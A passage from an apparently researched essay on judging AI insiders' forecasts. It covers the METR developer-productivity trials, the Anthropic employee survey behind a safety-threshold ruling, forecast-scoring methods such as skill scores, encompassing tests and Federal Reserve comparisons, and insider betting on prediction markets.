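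The answers would be close to probabilities only if panellists reported the average share they expected and nearly everyone on the panel agreed in 2030. Agreement looks unlikely. Murphy said some people already thought in 2025 that the slow scenario had arrived, which another commenter found hard to believe. People who disagree that much about the present will probably still disagree in 2030.

Murphy at first defended the original presentation. Asking about the panel's future opinion gives the question a definite answer, so the institute can reward accuracy on a subject that nobody officially measures. This is a good reason to ask the question, but the answers are still not probabilities. Titotal, the blogger who had criticised the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, also took up the objection. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and the post announcing it. Both now say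 that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The error does not affect the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue, which came from direct questions.

Bouchard also objected that the panel had no option for little or no progress. The slow scenario even included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher, which Metaculus forecasters did not expect until 2032. Calling such a world "slow" may have led people to expect more progress. Murphy replied that "best match" covers outcomes below the slow scenario. In software, the slow scenario now looks modest, since by November 2026 AI could finish tasks that take a person a working week. But panellists didn't know that in 2025, and a survey should let people say they expect very little progress.

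### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Better questions don't help when people don't know the answer. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested whether programmers can tell how much AI speeds them up. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do real work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

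The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. They predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, to predict the result.

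| | Effect of allowing AI on completion time | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

Months of experience barely changed the developers' minds about how much time AI saved them. But they were good at judging which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition. Developers find out how long every task takes, so they can learn to predict it, but they never see the same task done both with and without AI, so they get no feedback on how much time AI saved.

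Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. Some found that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster, but the evidence for that was mixed.

The slowdown itself may not apply to many other programmers. These developers were working on projects they knew extremely well, with more than a million lines of code on average and strict standards, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they were most familiar with. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues thought their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they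 expected better AI to speed up even these developers.

### Why the follow-up could not settle it

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

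METR considers these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer had one task like that and nine others that take two hours either way, AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer held back the big task, the experiment would show no effect.

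METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made participants choosier. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Developers who expect the most from AI are the least willing to work without it, so we learn least from the experiment about the people who report the largest gains. Their expectations may be somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The estimate for the developer who gained most was 25%. METR's intervals are more than 20 percentage points wide, so the difference between 6% and 12% could easily be noise.

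A newer design doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This gain is over Opus 4.6 rather than over working without AI, so it can't be compared directly with either of the earlier experiments. But it suggests that the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to how much AI helps with research now.

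### Faster at work that matters less

People who correctly report how much faster they work can also misjudge what that speed is worth. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

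AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work because it changes which tasks they choose. Suppose a researcher used to spend her whole 40-hour week on experiments. Now she spends 20 hours on experiments, at the same speed as before, and 20 hours using AI to make charts that would have taken her 200 hours by hand. That week's work would take 220 hours without AI, so she could honestly report being 5.5 times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much to the project as 25 hours of experiments, her work has become 1.125 times as valuable (45 ÷ 40). METR suspects that Anthropic's staff report the increase in speed when asked about productivity, which would make their figures too high as a measure of research progress.

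Even the answers about value may be too high. Respondents recalled that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first experiment was under way then, and developers in it believed AI had given them a similar gain when they were actually slower. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the comparison is only suggestive. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

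METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively thinks they were more accurate because they knew about the earlier experiment, but they may instead have overcorrected for it. Their work may also suit AI less well.

The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while the rate was far higher among its staff and their contacts, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Answers to two questions that should have matched also differed noticeably. Someone who would need two months to match last month's work without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value without it. METR still thinks a typical gain of up to twofold is plausible. It recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers, who may judge their team's gains more accurately than individuals judge their own.

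Company surveys have had similar problems, with smaller samples. A forum post by the pseudonymous user wunan quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk on Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Heavy users of the model reported a median gain of twofold and a mean gain of over threefold. A mean that far above the median implies that a few people gave very large answers. Wijk suspected the figures were inflated, but also thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration.

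### Sixteen employees and a safety threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

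METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey, including that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who all put the probability at 1% would have produced the same result as 16 who all put it at 45%, which would be a serious risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people give any percentage.

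The sample was also small. If the 16 had been randomly selected staff and all had answered "unlikely", up to about 17% of all staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. METR treated this as a minor issue. It was more concerned that people might not know the answer, given how badly developers had judged AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time using a model could estimate the most it might achieve with better tools.

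The survey's wording could have nudged people towards low answers. Its title included "ASL 4", the name of a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and according to the introduction, the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR called these issues minor too, but they would all bias the answers in the same direction.

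Five of the 16 employees did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But following up with only one side can bias a survey even when everyone is honest. Nobody asked the other 11 whether they had been thinking of a harder threshold, and some may have been.

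Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person was clearly answering a different one. In its original review, METR called counting the missing answer as a no a significant problem. An accurate summary would have said that, after follow-up, 15 people were below 50% and one had not answered directly. METR dropped the objection in its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

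METR also thought the survey set too high a bar by asking about full automation. Progress could accelerate enormously without that if AI could run every experiment and people only chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, on months of use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research, and on unpublished information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. The employees seem to have been right, even though their survey was not good evidence for their view.

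### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Anthropic's surveys of how much AI speeds up its staff probably overstated the effect, while its survey about the safety threshold was more likely to understate AI's capabilities. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias by adjusting every insider's claim downward. They need to know what the speaker might gain, and from whom.

| Influence on insiders | Likely bias | Evidence that would reveal it |
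|---|---|---|
| The company needs investors | Progress looks faster | Bolder claims to investors than in internal plans from the same month |
| The company wants to hire researchers | Progress looks faster and more important | Recruits who find that the internal models are less impressive than the company had suggested |
| The company wants to stay below its own safety threshold | Progress looks slower | Private estimates closer to the threshold than public ones, or definitions that change as models approach it |
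| People who believe in the project are more likely to join and stay | Forecasts are too early | Forecasts by the same people before they join and after they leave |
| Staff discuss AI with each other | Too much agreement, in either direction | A wider spread of answers when people reply privately, before any discussion |

Companies that must raise billions for computing power, and employees who own shares, benefit financially when investors have high expectations. Newsroom America mentions Anthropic's recent stock market flotation in the same article as the claim that AI may have doubled the company's pace of progress. The timing shows a motive to exaggerate, but it is not evidence that anyone did. When an executive predicts powerful AI next year, readers cannot tell from the prediction alone whether it is sincere or meant to raise money.

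Comparing what a company tells different audiences is more informative. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic made AI's effect on its research sound smaller than it did in its November filing for the share sale. A company that played progress down in safety documents and up for investors would produce this pattern. But there could also have been real progress in the three months between the documents. Anthropic could also have been warning investors about a risk in the filing, since companies selling shares can face legal action if they leave out something important.

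The two versions of the August report are a better comparison because they described the same models at the same time. The private version put the speed-up closer to the threshold than the public wording suggested. The public version may therefore have understated the speed-up, though this doesn't show that Anthropic intended to mislead anyone. The company also gave METR the private version, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had mainly wanted to hide the number.

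The motive to understate grows as tests run out. A company that has promised to act when a model passes a certain test has little room for interpretation. Once its models pass nearly all the tests, it has to choose new evidence and decide how much weight to give it, just when crossing the threshold would be most costly. Outsiders could check for this bias more easily if companies said in advance what evidence they would use when the tests stopped working.

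Selection can distort forecasts even when everyone is honest. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to apply to an AI company, and those who lose faith are more likely to leave. If 80% of staff would expect human-level AI soon whether or not it was near, outsiders learn almost nothing about its timing from the fact that 80% expect it. The selected group can still be right, as the early OpenAI staff who believed in larger models were. Industry panellists made forecasts similar to those of other experts, which is weak evidence against a strong selection effect, but only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked at one of five leading AI companies.

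Conversation makes a group's agreement less informative. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* people give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 16 employees give as much information as four independent judges, and with 0.5 they give less than two would. Nobody has measured the correlation at an AI company, but colleagues who see the same demonstrations and read the same internal messages probably share many errors. Staff voting in Anthropic's emoji polls could also have seen their colleagues' earlier votes.

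Outside reviewers also work under constraints. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February risk report, although it removed nothing and allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. A company with a veto could allow favourable reviews and block the others. Here Anthropic allowed a review in which METR called its evidence inadequate, so the veto does not seem to have protected the company much. Readers could at least see the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment.

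### Do insiders pay for being wrong?

Insiders also have reasons to be accurate. AI research is a small field, and people remember bold predictions. Critics still bring up Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, and investors who feel misled may invest less next time. A bad forecast can also waste a company's money, because managers use forecasts to decide how many chips to order and which models to train. Internal plans are therefore better evidence of what a company believes than interviews with its leaders, though a company may also buy chips because it fears that a competitor will.

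A wrong forecast does the most damage to a forecaster's reputation when it has a clear meaning and an early deadline. If a company's forecast about 2035 is wrong, the penalty will come long after the company has raised its money, and it will be small if most of the industry made the same mistake. Musk has missed deadlines for self-driving cars for a decade and can still attract attention and investment. Employees who answer anonymous surveys have less reason to exaggerate than their chief executive, but they also lose nothing if they are wrong.

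Reputation and money can discourage people from saying things they don't believe, but they do less to prevent honest mistakes. Becker and colleagues offered the economists and machine learning experts up to $50 each for an accurate forecast of the developer trial, and about a third of them up to $100. On average, those experts' forecasts were further from the truth than the developers' forecasts.

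## How can one test whether an insider's forecasts carry information?

An insider can get every date wrong and still know something useful. Suppose events always take exactly twice as long as an engineer forecasts, so that one she expects in six months takes a year and one she expects in a year takes two. Anyone who notices the pattern can double her estimates and get the right dates. A colleague who answers "about 15 months" for both events is closer on average, but nobody can correct his forecasts this way, because they don't show which event will come first.

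The engineer's forecasts are badly calibrated but fully informative. The same principle applies to real people, though the corrections are much rougher. Todd's rule, for example, is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Testing an insider only for accuracy can therefore miss what they know.

### Scoring an insider against a baseline

The usual way to compare a forecaster with a baseline is the skill score:

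skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

If an insider's Brier score averages 0.15 and the trend line's averages 0.20, the insider's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.20, or 25%. A perfect forecaster scores 100%, one who only matches the trend line scores zero, and one who does worse gets a negative score. Both have to answer the same questions, because some questions are easy for everyone. For example, someone who gives a 5% chance to each of many unlikely events will average about 0.05 if about 5% of them happen, even without any special knowledge.

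For quantities such as benchmark scores, forecasters can use the average squared error instead of the Brier score. The skill score depends heavily on the baseline. AI Digest's respondents predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 88% at the end of 2025, and it was 80.9%. Their skill was 92% against a forecast of "no change" from the 55% record at the start of the survey, but only 40% against "no change" from the 71.7% record that OpenAI's o3 set around the same time.

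Forecasts can also contain excellent information and still have a terrible skill score. Suppose the scores on four benchmarks rise by 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. A trend line predicted 10 points for each, and an insider predicted 10, 20, 30 and 40. The average squared error is 37.5 for the trend and 187.5 for the insider, so the insider's skill relative to the trend is −400%. But the insider ranked the four benchmarks correctly, and halving the insider's predictions gives the exact rise for each. The trend line's predictions were all the same, so they contained no information about which benchmark would rise most.

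### Adding the insider to the trend

To find out whether an insider adds anything, a researcher can take past questions and fit an equation that includes both forecasts:

outcome = *a* + *b* × trend forecast + *c* × insider's forecast + error

The regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the outcomes. If *c* is clearly different from zero, the insider's forecast helps predict the outcome even for someone who already has the trend. If *c* is close to zero, the insider's forecast may still be accurate, but it adds little to the trend.

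Economists call this an encompassing test, because one forecast "encompasses" a second if the second adds no information to the first. Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, developed a version that tests whether one model's forecasts help explain another model's errors. Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, put both forecasts into one regression, as above, to compare models of American economic growth.

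The size of *c* also shows how much the insider's forecasts need to be scaled. An insider who always predicts twice the actual change would get a coefficient of 0.5. Forecasts that are always too high by the same amount don't affect *c*, because the constant *a* absorbs the error. A negative *c* would mean that the outcome tends to move in the opposite direction from the insider's forecast. The coefficients can also serve as weights for combining the two forecasts, if there are enough past questions to estimate them well.

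The test is easy to get wrong with AI data because time horizons have grown so much since 2019 that almost anything else that rose over the same years would seem to predict them. Fair and Shiller avoided this by using growth rates instead of the level of output. For time horizons, a researcher could use the number of doublings between the forecast date and the outcome date. Fair and Shiller also took care that no forecast used information from after its date. A trend forecast backdated to 2025 therefore has to use METR's figures from before the January 2026 revision. For yes-or-no questions, the researcher can convert both forecasts to log-odds and fit a logistic regression.

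A large *c* can come from public news rather than private information. A field tracker who read about Minerva on the day Google published it would easily have beaten the old trend on MATH. A test for private information should therefore use the best public forecast from the same day as its baseline, such as the median of several good field trackers. If the insider's forecast still adds information, the insider either knows something the trackers don't or is better at interpreting public information.

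### What the Federal Reserve knew

Economists have run this test on a group of insiders, the staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The staff forecast inflation and economic growth before each meeting of the committee that sets interest rates. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for five years and then publishes them, so researchers can compare them with private forecasts from the same time.

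*Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000) found that the Fed knew a considerable amount about inflation that commercial forecasters did not. The working paper, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996), compared Fed forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with forecasts from three commercial sources, one of which was a monthly survey of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms. For each date, Romer and Romer calculated the difference between the Fed's forecast and the commercial one, and tested whether it predicted the commercial forecasters' errors.

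The gap between the Fed's forecasts and commercial ones predicted the commercial forecasters' errors very well. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, the coefficient on the gap was typically between 1 and 1.5. With a coefficient of 1, if commercial forecasters expect 4% inflation and the Fed expects 5%, inflation will on average be 5%. Someone who had both forecasts should therefore have ignored the commercial one. A coefficient above 1 suggests that the Fed's staff could have moved further from the commercial forecast. Romer and Romer found an equally important advantage in the Fed's forecasts of economic output.

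The advantage did not last at every range. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, reran the comparison with data up to 2001, putting the Fed's forecast and the median private forecast into one regression. They also compared both with a naive forecast that inflation would stay at its average over the previous four quarters, which gives the skill figures here:

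| Inflation forecasts | 1974–1991 | 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on the Fed's forecast, current quarter | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Coefficient on the Fed's forecast, a year ahead | 1.57 | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Fed's skill, current quarter | 56% | 38% |
| Fed's skill, a year ahead | 62% | 24% |
| Private forecasters' skill, current quarter | 50% | 15% |
| Private forecasters' skill, a year ahead | 38% | −18% |

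The Fed kept its advantage in forecasting the current quarter. A year ahead, the later regression showed no clear sign that the Fed's forecast added information, although that forecast was still more accurate than the private one. One possible reason is that private forecasts were too high or too low by a fairly steady amount, which would make them less accurate but no less informative. Another is that 40 quarters are too few to detect a modest advantage. For economic growth a year ahead, the Fed's forecast was worse than a forecast of average growth, with a skill of −29%, and its coefficient in the regression was negative.

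Romer and Romer had attributed the Fed's forecasting advantage to its large specialised staff. D'Agostino and Whelan point out that the staff was still large after 1991, so it cannot easily explain why the longer-range advantage disappeared. The staff probably did help with forecasts for the current quarter, by following monthly data releases and one-off events such as changes in state sales taxes. At longer ranges, the Fed may have had an advantage because it knew more about its own future policy and how much inflation it would tolerate, but it became more open about its policy in the 1990s. Inflation also became steadier and harder to predict, which left less for anyone to know in advance.

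AI companies, like the Fed, partly control what they forecast. If the comparison holds, the advantage of a company's staff over outside forecasters should shrink when the company publishes more about its plans.

An AI company could also easily copy the Fed's practice of publishing old forecasts. Every quarter, staff could record forecasts of benchmark scores, release dates and research speed, give them to an outside body such as METR, and allow publication two years later, when the forecasts would be much less useful to competitors. A company that redacts its current evidence could still build a record that outsiders could check.

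### Bias, information and noise

An insider can forecast more accurately than an outsider without knowing any secrets, by being more consistent. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three reasons why one forecaster is more accurate than another. *Bias* is a steady tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. *Information* is the part of the variation in someone's forecasts that correlates with what happens. *Noise* is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when an employee says 60% on Monday and 40% on Friday although nothing has changed.

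Outsiders can correct for bias once they know its size, for example by lowering every forecast from someone who is always too optimistic. They can reduce noise by averaging several people's forecasts. Neither remedy helps if a forecaster has no information.

Satopää and colleagues applied their model to forecasts from four years of tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, to learn how training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters had improved accuracy. Less noise explained a surprisingly large part of the improvement. According to the summary in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, working in teams greatly reduced noise at all ranges but improved information only in the short term. In a later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise,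 while prediction markets also extract more information.

A superforecaster whose estimates have little noise could therefore get a better Brier score than an engineer who has seen the next model but whose estimates are noisy. Adding the engineer's forecasts to a public forecast might still improve it more, but comparing Brier scores alone would not show this.

The model analyses two groups together (slides from the business school INSEAD, 2023). For AI, the best pair would be employees who have used an unreleased model and colleagues in similar jobs who have not. If access matters, the first group should have more information, mainly on questions about the next few months. If the first group forecasts better only because its noise is lower, its members are probably more careful forecasters. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has too few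 members from leading AI companies to make one.

### How many questions are enough?

An insider with a real advantage may need years to demonstrate it. Suppose again that the insider's Brier score is 0.15 and the trend's is 0.20. The gap of 0.05 is an average over questions on which the insider sometimes does much better than the trend and sometimes much worse. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. With *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.25/√*n*. For 100 questions it is 0.025, so the gap is two standard errors, about the usual threshold for statistical significance.

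Even with 100 questions, the test is unreliable. An insider whose true advantage is 0.05 will fail about half the time, because the measured gap will be smaller than that. With about 200 questions, the insider has an 80% chance of passing. Detecting an advantage half as large with the same reliability takes four times as many questions.

AI questions are also far from independent. If the correlation between the differences on pairs of questions averages 0.1, the 100 questions are worth 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about nine independent ones, by the formula for correlated opinions. The standard error then rises to about 0.08, which is larger than the gap.

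Asking more questions of the same sort barely helps, because at that correlation even 10,000 would give slightly less information than ten independent ones. A researcher has to lower the correlation instead, by asking about different subjects and companies and by spreading the questions over several years. If the average correlation falls to 0.01, 100 questions give about as much information as 50 independent ones.

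The 2022 forecasting tournament had 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Even if all 38 were independent, a gap of 0.05 would have been only 1.2 standard errors on these assumptions, so it is not surprising that the organisers could not distinguish the most accurate group from the least accurate.

A test needs far fewer forecasts when the insider practically knows the answer. Suppose the public gives a 30% chance that a company will release a model this month, and an employee who has seen the schedule says 95%. If the model comes out, the employee's Brier score is 0.0025 and the public's is 0.49. With gaps of that size, a handful of separate releases would be strong evidence. Outsiders can therefore test quite quickly whether someone knows a company's release schedule, but not whether the same person has slightly better judgement about where AI will be in 2030.

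### Choosing whom to score

People usually start paying attention to forecasters after a striking success, so they can mistake luck for skill. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average about one of them will get all ten right. If that person works at an AI company, journalists may well credit inside knowledge.

Long records don't remove the problem. If 100 forecasters who are no better than the baseline are each scored on 100 independent questions, with the same standard error of 0.025, the best of them will typically appear to beat the baseline by about 0.06. That is more than the real advantage in the earlier example. Someone who looked only at the best forecaster's record would find the result statistically significant and have no reason to doubt it.

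Eric Schmidt's successful forecast about AI mathematicians shows why it is hard to tell whether an insider's forecasts carry information. People noticed it in 2026 because it had come true, and nobody has a full list of the executives who made equally bold forecasts in 2025. Forecasters also repeat their good predictions in interviews and leave out the others.

In a fair test, the researcher chooses the forecasters before the outcomes are known. For example, she could list everyone who works on training at a company, collect forecasts from all of them in January and score them all in December. If it is too late for that, she can split the record in two, pick the best forecasters from the first half and score them only on the second. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* used later data in this way to study traders on the prediction market Polymarket. It found that about 3% of accounts belonged to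 skilled traders and that 44% of those traders remained skilled in the later data, which is less than half but much more than luck would produce.

Some searches for insiders openly make the mistake of selecting accounts partly for winning. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* looks for Polymarket accounts, which it calls "Orcas", that stick to a few subjects and win more than 75% of their long-shot bets, defined as bets of over $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* reports that 152 Orcas that did especially well in military markets won 97.2% of the time on average. The Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found that only 14% of long shots win across the whole site, but selecting accounts for winning would produce some of that gap even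 if none of them had inside information.

Luck alone would produce some accounts like these. If 10,000 people each make three independent bets with a 14% chance of success, about 27 of them will win all three. The category is still useful for finding accounts to investigate, and it includes most of the notorious cases that journalists had already reported. To estimate how many of the accounts belong to insiders, researchers would have to select accounts by features visible before the outcome, such as being new and placing a large bet on one subject, and then measure how often they win.

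### Bets as evidence

A bet is better evidence of what an insider believes than a prediction in an interview, because an executive who predicts a breakthrough in an interview loses little if it never comes. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price is roughly the market's probability. Someone who pays 30 cents probably thinks the chance is above 30%, and loses the 30 cents if the event doesn't happen. A larger bet is stronger evidence, but its size has to be judged relative to the bettor's wealth.

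The market price is also a demanding baseline, because it already reflects what other traders know. To make money consistently, a trader has to add information to it. *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* (Gomez-Cram) summarises a study of 1.7 million accounts, in which about 3% made persistent profits and accounted for most of the accuracy of prices. Most of these traders are probably just good at analysing public news. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that the same study flagged 1,950 accounts, about one in 900, as possibly trading on private information.

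Several suspicious bets have concerned AI releases. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. This alone is weak evidence of inside knowledge, because someone who followed rumours carefully could have made the same bet.

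The bets on OpenAI's web browser look more suspicious. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled it in 2025, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date, according to data from the company Unusual Whales, reported by Wired and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In total, Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts on the release dates of products including GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. The company considered features such as account age, trading history and bet size, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

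In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that they had used confidential information in prediction markets. This is the best confirmation so far that someone at a leading AI company has done so. But OpenAI did not disclose which bets the employee made, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the flagged accounts belonged to that employee.

The most detailed case involves an AI company but not an AI release. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential search data to bet on which people would top Google's annual list of searches. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked about $2.75 million in seven weeks and made about $1.2 million. Hively (2026), in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*, reports that the account first raised suspicion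 because it had won 22 of 23 bets. Those bets were not independent, because a single look at the list could have settled most of them. The account's bet on the musician d4vd to come first is stronger evidence of inside information than its win rate, because the market put the chance near zero (Fortune, 2026).

Larger studies suggest that such trading is common, though they can't prove it in individual cases. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir examined over 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pair of trader and market on five signals, including the bet's size, timing and profit, and flagged 210,718 pairs as suspicious. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above chance. Some of that success comes from selecting bets partly on profit. Mitts and Ofir also acknowledge that some of the patterns could be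 coincidences, and that an apparent bet on secret information may have been a hedge, since they can't see a trader's whole portfolio.

In all the AI cases, the bettors seem to have known about decisions their companies had already made or facts their companies already had. Knowing next week's launch date doesn't require forecasting skill. The bets are good evidence that insiders have valuable short-range information, but almost no evidence about whether the same people can predict what AI will do in three years.

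### Did the forecast move before the news?

An insider with private information should change their forecast before the public learns the reason. Nechepurenko measures something similar in market prices:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final price − opening price)

Suppose a contract opens at 20 cents, rises to 60 cents before any public news, and pays $1. Half of the 80-cent rise came before the news, so the score is 0.5. The same formula works for one person's probabilities. An employee who went from 20% to 60% before an announcement would also score 0.5, while an outsider who stayed at 20% until the announcement would score zero. A single high score could be luck, and a fair test has to include the employee's revisions about events that never happened.

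The right data for this simple calculation are hard to find. Nechepurenko started with 12,708 markets in which insiders might have had an advantage, and could calculate a usable version of the score for only 88. The result was stable in only 12 of those when he slightly changed the assumed time of the news. In a check on a sample of events, two attempts to date each event gave the same date only 58% of the time.

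Vague wording caused much of the trouble. Of 32 markets linked to documented cases of suspected insider trading, 14 depended on terms such as "strike" or "custody", which could be dated to several different moments. The date of an AI release can be similarly unclear. A company may let a few customers try a model in April, announce it in May and open it to everyone in June. A forecast of an April "release" could then look well informed or uninformed, depending on which date counts.

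Deadlines also complicate the score. If a contract asks whether a model will come out by the end of June, its price should fall as June passes without a release. If the release then comes on the 29th, the score may be negative even though nobody had misleading information. Correcting for this moved some, but not all, of Nechepurenko's negative averages close to zero. He estimated that it would take about 14 confirmed insider cases to show that a reasonably good detector was better than chance, but his method could score only one of the 32 documented markets.

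An organization's actions can also reveal its forecasts. Romer and Romer found that when the Fed raised its target interest rate by one percentage point, its inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point above those of private forecasters, though the estimate was only marginally significant. Private forecasters responded by raising their forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points, so they had learned something from the Fed's action without seeing its forecast. An AI company's chip orders might be informative in the same way, though outsiders would have to separate what the company expects of AI from what it expects of its competitors.

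Most insiders can't practically use bets to show what they know. OpenAI forbids employees to use confidential information in prediction markets, and other companies are extending their share-trading rules to cover these markets. The insiders who bet anyway are a small and unrepresentative group. Honest employees would have to use sealed forecasts instead, which risk their reputation but not their job.

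### Checking a single statement

Most readers will have only one sentence from an insider's interview or post, rather than 100 scored forecasts. A few questions can help them decide how much attention that sentence deserves.

1. Is the forecast dated, and could people agree on whether it came true? Zuckerberg said whose code he meant and ruled out autocomplete, while Amodei left people arguing about what "the code" was. A useful test is to imagine an optimist and a sceptic trying to agree today on what would count. If they couldn't, the speaker can probably claim success whatever happens.

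2. Does it differ from the trend? Readers should work out the baseline before they look at the insider's number, because otherwise it is easy to choose a trend that makes the forecast look either bold or ordinary. Schrittwieser's forecast, which he took from METR's public trend, fails this check. Where no trend exists, the forecasts of good field trackers can serve as the baseline.

3. Did the speaker have access to something relevant? Amodei could see how much of Anthropic's code AI was writing, but he had no comparable view of the rest of the industry. The evidence also has to reach as far ahead as the forecast does.

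4. Do the speaker's revisions come before public news? Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, but his large revision in November 2026 came just after METR's report on Anthropic, so he was probably responding to the same news as everyone else. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, were already reporting large gains from AI in April.

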